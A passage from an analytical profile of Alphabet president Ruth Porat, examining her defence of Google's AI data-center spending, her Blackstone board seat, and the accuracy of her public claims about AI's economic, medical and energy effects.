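Porat's part in the sale is unclear. Pichai and Ashkenazi presented it to investors, and Ashkenazi explained the financial reasoning. Bankers at Goldman Sachs brought in Berkshire with a weekend phone call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Goldman’s Weekend Call to Berkshire Spurs an $80 Billion Deal* (2026). The best evidence that Porat was involved is Hinchliffe's remark, after describing the infrastructure budget and the share sale, that she is "behind much of that work", but this could easily refer to the data centers alone. Porat spent decades raising money for companies and would be an obvious person to consult, but neither the announcement nor the presentation names her.

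Other executives also spoke publicly for Google about two recent infrastructure deals. Pichai told investors in June that buying Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centers, would help Google bring new capacity to market faster. Kurian spoke for Google in May when it set up a data center company with the investment firm Blackstone. Porat is therefore associated with the spending mainly because she defends it in public.

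### Porat's case for the spending

Porat's main argument at Fortune's Most Powerful Women Summit on 12 October 2026 was that a company has to build before it is certain of demand. "By the time you need it, it's too late," she said (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). A data center and its power supply take years to build, so a company that waits for proof of demand may have nothing to sell once it has that proof. Pichai calls AI the most profound platform shift of our lifetimes, and on that view missing it would do much more harm than building somewhat too much. As an example, Porat cited Google's turn to AI in 2016, which she credits for the company's position today.

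She also said Google was "capacity constrained", meaning customers wanted more compute than it could supply. Asked whether spending had peaked, she said the opportunity "extends for quite some time".

Porat has also argued that a company that demands an exact return too early will choose small wins. As CFO, she had pushed in the opposite direction, when some of the Other Bets had to show a path to profit in half the time they once had. The two positions can be reconciled because Google Fiber and the drone maker Titan had few paying customers, while Google's cloud business has more customers than it can serve. Still, her critics inside Alphabet made much the same argument about early returns against her in 2016.

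Chris Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, expects the boom to end in massive destruction of capital in the United States. Chinese companies charge little for their models, which anyone can download and run. If these models are nearly as good as the American ones, customers will not pay much more for the American ones, and the companies that spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them will not earn it back. Wood also considers China a technological peer of the United States in AI. Shontell, who put this argument to Porat at the summit, adds that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, told her that 70 percent of its usage comes from outside China.

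Porat called Wood's conclusion illogical. She said demand is strong enough to cause a shortage, so it makes no sense to claim that a company cannot earn a return on meeting it. In her view, the return depends on how much value Google adds for its customers and how efficiently it supplies the compute.

### Whether a shortage leads to returns

A shortage shows that customers want more compute at today's prices, but Alphabet needs about six years to earn back the cost of a server, and prices may fall before then. Suppose a server costs $6,000, costs $500 a year to run and brings in $2,500 in its first year. If it brings in the same amount every year, it makes a profit of $6,000 over six years. If competition cuts the price by a quarter each year, it brings in about $8,200 and loses roughly $800. There could be a shortage in the first year in both cases.

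Long contracts give Alphabet some protection against this. Its backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to but Alphabet has not yet earned, was $567.7 billion at the end of September 2026. A year earlier the cloud business, which accounts for most of it, had a backlog of $155 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. But the contracts protect Alphabet only if its customers can pay, and some of Google's large cloud customers are AI companies such as Anthropic. Wood expects cheap Chinese models to hurt these companies.

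Wood's argument is weaker against a company that rents out compute than against one that only sells access to a model, because even a free Chinese model has to run on chips, and Google can rent out its own. Shontell thinks Alphabet can afford its bets and that companies with less money are in more danger. That is probably right, though Alphabet has guaranteed other companies' data centers and would share some of their losses.

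The cloud results so far support Porat. Cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, and operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The operating margin widened to 36.2 percent, though some investors had feared it had peaked the quarter before. If customers were already switching to cheaper alternatives in large numbers, both revenue and margin should have been weaker. Google also cut the cost of running its Gemini models by 78 percent in 2025.

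These profits do not yet include most of the cost of the boom. In the third quarter, depreciation on Alphabet's property and equipment rose 49 percent from a year earlier to $8.4 billion, while capital expenditure rose 114 percent. If Alphabet kept spending at its third-quarter rate for a year, and all the money went on servers with a six-year life, quarterly depreciation would rise by about $8.6 billion. The actual increase is lower because buildings last longer, but the cloud business will need to keep growing quickly to maintain its margin.

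Investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 6 percent the day after it raised its spending forecast in July, and more than 11 percent in after-hours trading on 28 October, erasing over $280 billion of market value. The October fall had several causes. Search revenue grew 12 percent, below the 15 percent analysts had expected. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said that the cloud business had done well but "the problem is everything else", and reported a fear that AI was taking business from search. Lango called it "a 'how do we pay for it' problem" and thought investors were punishing Alphabet for funding its spending with shareholders' money instead of its own cash.

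A falling share price makes the data center plan more expensive. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter and intends to sell more, and when the price is 11 percent lower it has to issue about 12 percent more shares to raise the same amount. The weak search figures also matter for funding, because search advertising still provides much of the cash for the buildout. The lower share price does not prove that the data centers will lose money, since investors know little more about compute prices in 2030 than Porat does. She is right that current demand is real and profitable, but her reply to Wood does not show what the same servers will earn in four or five years.

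### Outside boards and the Blackstone venture

Porat has been a director of Blackstone, which manages more than $1.3 trillion, since 2020. She is also on the boards of the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg Philanthropies, and the Stanford Management Company, which invests the university's endowment. She is a trustee of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. Earlier, she spent ten years on Stanford's board of trustees. While at Morgan Stanley, she served on the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of bankers and investors who advise the Treasury on selling government debt.

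Most of these positions have little to do with Google's business, but Blackstone calls itself the world's largest provider of data centers. On 18 May 2026, Blackstone (2026) announced a joint company with Google that will rent out computing on Google's TPUs. Blackstone's funds are investing an initial $5 billion, and Google supplies the chips, software and services. The new company expects to have 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. Its chief executive, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, comes from Google. According to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*, Blackstone owns the majority, and the deal is worth about $25 billion including borrowed money.

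According to Rijo, $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog at the end of September came from Crux AI, a jointly owned company in which Google has a minority stake. Crux AI is probably the Blackstone company. If so, Blackstone, where Porat is a director, controls one of Google's large customers.

Alphabet and Blackstone have opposite interests when they negotiate the price of the chips. Porat owes loyalty to Blackstone's shareholders as a director and works for Alphabet's as an executive. Directors with such a conflict usually stay out of the discussion and the vote. Blackstone's announcement does not mention her board seat or any such arrangement. Kurian spoke for Google, which would be consistent with Porat staying uninvolved, but he would have been the natural choice anyway because the venture sells cloud computing.

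Under the American disclosure rules in Regulation S-K, a listed company must report a deal worth more than $120,000 if one of its directors or executives has a material interest in it. An interest that comes only from a seat on the other company's board does not count, so Alphabet would not have to report the venture because Porat sits on Blackstone's board. Blackstone cannot use that exemption, because Porat is an employee of its partner, so it has to judge whether her interest is material. Blackstone could reasonably decide that her interest is not material, since even a $16.8 billion contract is small for Alphabet, which has yearly revenue of about half a trillion dollars.

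## Public remarks on AI's benefits and risks, 2023 to 2026

As president, Porat speaks for Google to governments and other industries, and AI soon became the main subject of her speeches. Her argument has changed little since early 2024. She describes AI as what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that changes the whole economy as it spreads, as electricity did. She says it can speed up science, improve public services such as health care, raise growth and strengthen cybersecurity. But she says people adopt a technology much more slowly than engineers improve it, and she warns that the gains will not come unless companies and governments also guard against the harms.

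### First remarks in the new post

In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Porat described a call to her oncologist. She had breast cancer in 2001 and 2004, and after seeing Google's work on detecting the spread of the disease, she asked him whether the work was as important as she hoped. He replied that only AI could "democratize" health care, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CFO Cites Cancer Experience to Explain AI Optimism* (2024). Porat uses the word to mean giving every patient the insight that doctors at the best hospitals have.

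The economic argument appeared the same month in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which Porat wrote with five others at Google and Alphabet. They argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies because nearly every business can use it, it leads to further inventions, and it keeps improving. They also expect its benefits to take time, as electricity's did. Most American homes had no electricity for four decades after Thomas Edison demonstrated the light bulb in 1879. Businesses have to reorganize before they benefit from AI, and most of the gain has to come from slower sectors such as health care and construction, because digital companies employ only about 5 percent of American workers.

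Porat turned to energy in December 2024, writing in *A new approach to data center and clean energy growth* that American power projects took more than four years to get from proposal to construction, twice as long as in the early 2000s. Google responded with a partnership to build data centers next to new clean power plants.

A month later, in Davos again, she said it was not "a foregone conclusion" that the United States would stay ahead of China in AI. She estimated that American models were ahead by a year or more but thought China might be slightly ahead in spreading basic AI through its economy, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet CIO Porat Warns US Lead Over China on AI Not Guaranteed*. If the gains depend on adoption, as she argues in her paper, a Chinese lead in adoption could matter more than an American lead in models.

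### Cancer, energy and finance in 2025

On 31 May 2025 Porat spoke to the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the professional body for cancer doctors. Her speech, *AI breakthroughs are bringing hope to cancer research and treatment*, is her fullest account of AI in medicine. Her main example was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Mapping one protein used to take years, but AlphaFold predicted the shapes of about 200 million in months. These predictions can help researchers design drugs that block the proteins driving a tumor. She also described software that searches ASCO's long treatment guidelines and drafts paperwork for insurers.

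Porat's oncologist, Clifford Hudis, is now ASCO's chief executive. She told ASCO members that he calls AI "a critical part" of democratizing health care, while in other speeches he calls it the only way. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because AI alone does not supply surgeons or radiotherapy machines, and Porat told the doctors that early detection saves lives if treatment also becomes more widely available. Hudis is also no longer neutral, since ASCO built its guidelines assistant with Google.

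Porat also cites a program that screens people in Asia for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. It had done 700,000 scans by May 2025, and she hoped for more than 6 million over the next decade. By October 2026 the total was about 1 million, according to *Google's Ruth Porat survived cancer twice* (Lake, 2026). At the pace since May 2025, the program would need more than 20 years to reach 6 million.

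Six weeks after the ASCO speech, Porat spoke at an energy summit in Pittsburgh with President Trump. In *Expanding energy capacity, innovation and opportunity in the AI-driven economy* (2025), she announced that Google would invest $25 billion over two years in data centers and AI infrastructure in the region where PJM runs the electric grid, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states. Google also signed a $3 billion agreement to modernize two hydropower plants and promised free AI training to Pennsylvania's small businesses.

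#### "Mud on the windshield"

In her speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2025, Porat argued that AI can help clear the muddy windshield, her image since 2008 for poor risk data. Her example was money laundering. A criminal might open a business account and make dozens of deposits, each just under the $10,000 that a bank must report. A clerk who checks one transaction at a time sees nothing wrong. AI can look at all the deposits together, link the account's director to a name on a sanctions list, and alert the bank before the money goes abroad. She said that one of Google's banking clients had detected three times more financial crime risk this way, with 60 percent fewer false alarms.

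The comparison fits fraud, where the evidence is scattered across more records than any employee could read. It fits AIG less well, because AI could have revealed the danger in the company's credit default swaps only if someone had first collected the contracts and asked what would happen when mortgage securities lost value.

She applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. Companies take a median of 11 days to notice an intruder. Google had built an AI agent, Big Sleep, to find software flaws before attackers use them. According to Porat, it had already found a flaw that only attackers knew about, in time to stop them.

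#### Riyadh

In Riyadh that October, Porat described AI as moving at "two speeds", fast for discovery and slow for adoption (Estrada, 2025, *Google’s Ruth Porat*). Adoption, she said, requires "a fundamental rethink of every process". In May she had told the cancer doctors that AI was "not a panacea", but she was now bolder about medicine, saying, "We should be able to cure cancer in our lifetime" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Google President Ruth Porat*). Her evidence was still mainly AlphaFold and early detection. Knowing a protein's shape helps at the start of drug development, but a drug must then pass years of trials in patients, and many fail.

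### Answering critics in 2026

By 2026 Porat was spending more of her time addressing objections to AI. In May she said in Fast Company's *The New Rules of AI* (2026) that Google wanted to be "bold and responsible". She mentioned SynthID, which identifies content made with AI, and CodeMender, which finds and repairs security flaws. Asked why Google had been slow to release a chatbot, she said that models made things up, and gave the example of a parent who asks in the middle of the night about Tylenol for a feverish child and needs a correct answer.

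In June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, interviewed Porat at the Economic Club of New York, and much of the conversation was about electricity bills and jobs. She argued that anyone who thinks AI's benefits are worth pursuing also has a duty to guard against its harms, Hinchliffe reported. At the Fortune summit in October, she said there would be no chance to capture the upside without protection against the downside, according to Brady (2026) in *Alphabet's Ruth Porat brings a pragmatic optimism to the AI race*. When the interviewer asked what winning would look like for Alphabet, she talked about responsible deployment instead of rankings, Lake reported.

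### The growth forecasts

The size of the upside varies from speech to speech:

| Date | Gain in output | Where | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | over $1 trillion a year | United States | by 2030 |
| Early 2025 | $4 trillion a year | United States | by 2030 |
| May 2025 | about $20 trillion | World | by 2030 |
| August 2025 | "potentially in the trillions" | World | next 10 years |
| October 2025 | $200 billion | Saudi Arabia | not given |
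| June 2026 | about $4 trillion | United States | "next several years" |

The $4 trillion figure for the United States, which SIEPR's *Google's 'radical rethink'* (2025) reported from a Stanford event, is about four times the one Porat had given a few months earlier for the same country and year. The $20 trillion is probably a cumulative total, since the market research firm IDC had forecast a cumulative $19.9 trillion through 2030. IDC expected AI to add 3.5 percent to world output in 2030, which would be less than $5 trillion worldwide and is hard to reconcile with $4 trillion for the United States alone.

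Porat was most careful at Jackson Hole, where she told the central bankers that estimates of the gain from AI "differ greatly" depending on assumptions about how quickly it spreads. The gain could be large in all the forecasts, but they vary too widely to show how much spending on data centers it would justify.

### Did AI halve the time to review slides?

Porat told the cancer doctors and the central bankers that a Google model had halved the time pathologists need to review slides. The model looks for breast cancer cells that have spread to the lymph nodes. Google's David Steiner and colleagues published a test of it in the *American Journal of Surgical Pathology* in 2018. Six pathologists each read 70 digitized slides twice, once unaided and once with the software outlining suspicious areas, with a break between readings so that they would forget the first.

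On slides with very small tumors, the average time fell 47 percent, from 116 seconds to 61. On slides without cancer, it fell 19 percent, from 137 seconds to 111. Porat's "half" is therefore right only for slides with small tumors. Most of the lymph nodes that pathologists check for breast cancer contain no tumor, so the saving in a normal working day would be well under half. With the software, the pathologists found 91 percent of the small tumors instead of 83 percent, a useful gain but smaller than the "far greater accuracy" Porat described.

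A later trial in Utrecht, which Van Dooijeweert and colleagues published in 2024, tested similar software from another company on 190 specimens from real patients. Pathologists using the software worked faster and ordered fewer extra laboratory stains. The trial took place at one hospital, and the researchers did not assign specimens at random, but the result suggests the benefit extends beyond experiments.

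### Data centers and electricity prices

In New York, Porat said that data centers had slowed the rise in electricity prices through 2024. The reasoning is sound where the grid has spare capacity, because data centers spread its fixed costs over more electricity. Where the grid has none, they raise prices unless they pay for the expansion themselves. For example, if a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour must cover 10 cents of those costs. If a data center buys another 2.5 billion, the amount falls to 8 cents. But if the utility has to spend $400 million a year on new lines and power plants to serve the data center, the amount rises to 11.2 cents.

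Porat credited the finding to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to the Economic Club of New York's *Unlocking AI's Potential with Ruth Porat*. She probably meant a 2025 study by the laboratory's Ryan Wiser and colleagues, who found that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more between 2019 and 2024. But they compared states by growth in total demand, which can come from factories or new residents as well as data centers.

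Energy conditions have also changed since 2024. Data centers' electricity use grew by 17 percent worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). American household electricity prices are rising faster than inflation, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *A Grid New Deal AI Energy and Equitable Growth* (2026).

The clearest evidence against Porat's claim comes from PJM, where Google is investing its $25 billion. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in mid-2024 to about $270 for the next. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the second auction's $14.7 billion cost. A Bloomberg analysis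 cited in Semafor's *Nvidia exec touts ‘significant’ data center benefits* found monthly electricity costs up to 267 percent higher than five years earlier in areas near many data centers. This evidence is weaker because the 267 percent figure is the most extreme case and fuel prices also changed.

#### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

High electricity bills helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address in February 2026, and Porat signed it for Google at the White House. The pledge commits technology companies to pay for their data centers' power so that households do not have to.

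*Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Corio, 2026) sets out Google's own commitments. Google will pay for all the power its data centers use and for new infrastructure "directly driven by our growth", and it will bring new power plants onto the grid. Porat added in New York that Google would pay for infrastructure built for it even if the company never used it. Google also moves computing work away from very hot or cold days, which frees about one gigawatt for other customers.

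Hinchliffe describes the pledge as a promise to cover any increase in energy prices, which goes further than Google's text. If Google pays for a new power line, households don't have to. But when its demand raises the price in a PJM auction, every customer pays the higher price, and Google's commitment does not clearly cover the difference. New power plants would help, though they may take years to come online.

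Google's choice of energy has changed as well. The 2024 partnership was for carbon-free power. In 2025 Porat praised the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, for rejecting "climate extremism" and supporting coal, gas and nuclear power, according to The Daily Climate's *Google backs fossil fuels to power AI, signaling retreat from climate goals*. In March 2026 she told an energy conference that the US would need every source of energy and was "not full throttle on energy", according to Mining Weekly's *US needs more energy development to power AI, Google president says*.

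### Nine jobs for every one

Porat also said in New York that each job Google creates at a data center brings nine more to the community. She attributed the figure to unnamed "third parties", and Corio gives the same figure without a source. Such estimates usually come from models that add up jobs at suppliers and in the shops and restaurants where employees spend their wages.

Economists criticize these models because they often assume that the new workers would otherwise have been idle, and because they leave out jobs lost elsewhere when labor becomes more expensive. The ratio also looks high partly because data centers employ so few people. By Google's figure, a site with 100 employees would support 900 other jobs, a modest return if the site cost several billion dollars or received large tax breaks. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated that a new factory job in an American city leads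 to about 1.6 local service jobs and a high-tech job to about five, both well below Google's figure of nine.

Porat relies on history when she discusses AI's wider effect on work. She likes to recall that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would become unnecessary, but there are now more of them, and still a shortage. Ben-Ishai and colleagues point out that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator. But they also note that modern AI can take over non-routine mental work, which earlier machines could not, so the precedent is less reassuring than it looks.

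In New York, Porat said that "tasks are changing, but not careers", and that "jobs will be destroyed". The second statement is more realistic, and she had cut jobs in her own finance department in 2024. She proposes training, with some help from public policy for people between jobs. Google is paying to train 30,000 new electrical apprentices by 2030, when the country will need 130,000 more electrical workers. However, according to her own paper, earlier American programs for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade often required them to give up income while they studied, and many did not earn more afterward.

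### Regulation, safety and extinction

At Jackson Hole, Porat listed the risks as unsafe or irresponsible use, energy and the labor transition. She also treats cyberattacks as a growing threat. She often presents these risks as obstacles to adoption. Ben-Ishai and colleagues spell out the reasoning, warning that both real and perceived harms could slow AI's spread, which would make public distrust itself a danger. A machine-written profile published with *Bonus* (2026) attributes to her the view that American anxiety about AI is its greatest threat to national security, though this is weaker evidence than a recording.

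In her clearest statement on regulation, at Stanford in 2025, Porat called the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule "befuddling". The rule limited exports of advanced chips to many countries, including Switzerland and Israel, and she argued that these countries would turn to other suppliers. Google sells computing abroad, so it had a commercial interest in the issue. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

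Porat does not mention human extinction, loss of control over AI systems or slowing AI development in the full texts of her ASCO, Pittsburgh and Jackson Hole speeches. No such statement is known from her interviews, though short press accounts could have left one out. The 2024 paper mentions safety as something society must get right, then sets it aside to focus on the economy. Porat came closest at the Fortune summit, where she called for governance of "financial risk, the model risk, the build-out risk". "Model risk" could refer to dangerous behavior by AI systems or, as in banking, to losses from relying on a faulty model.
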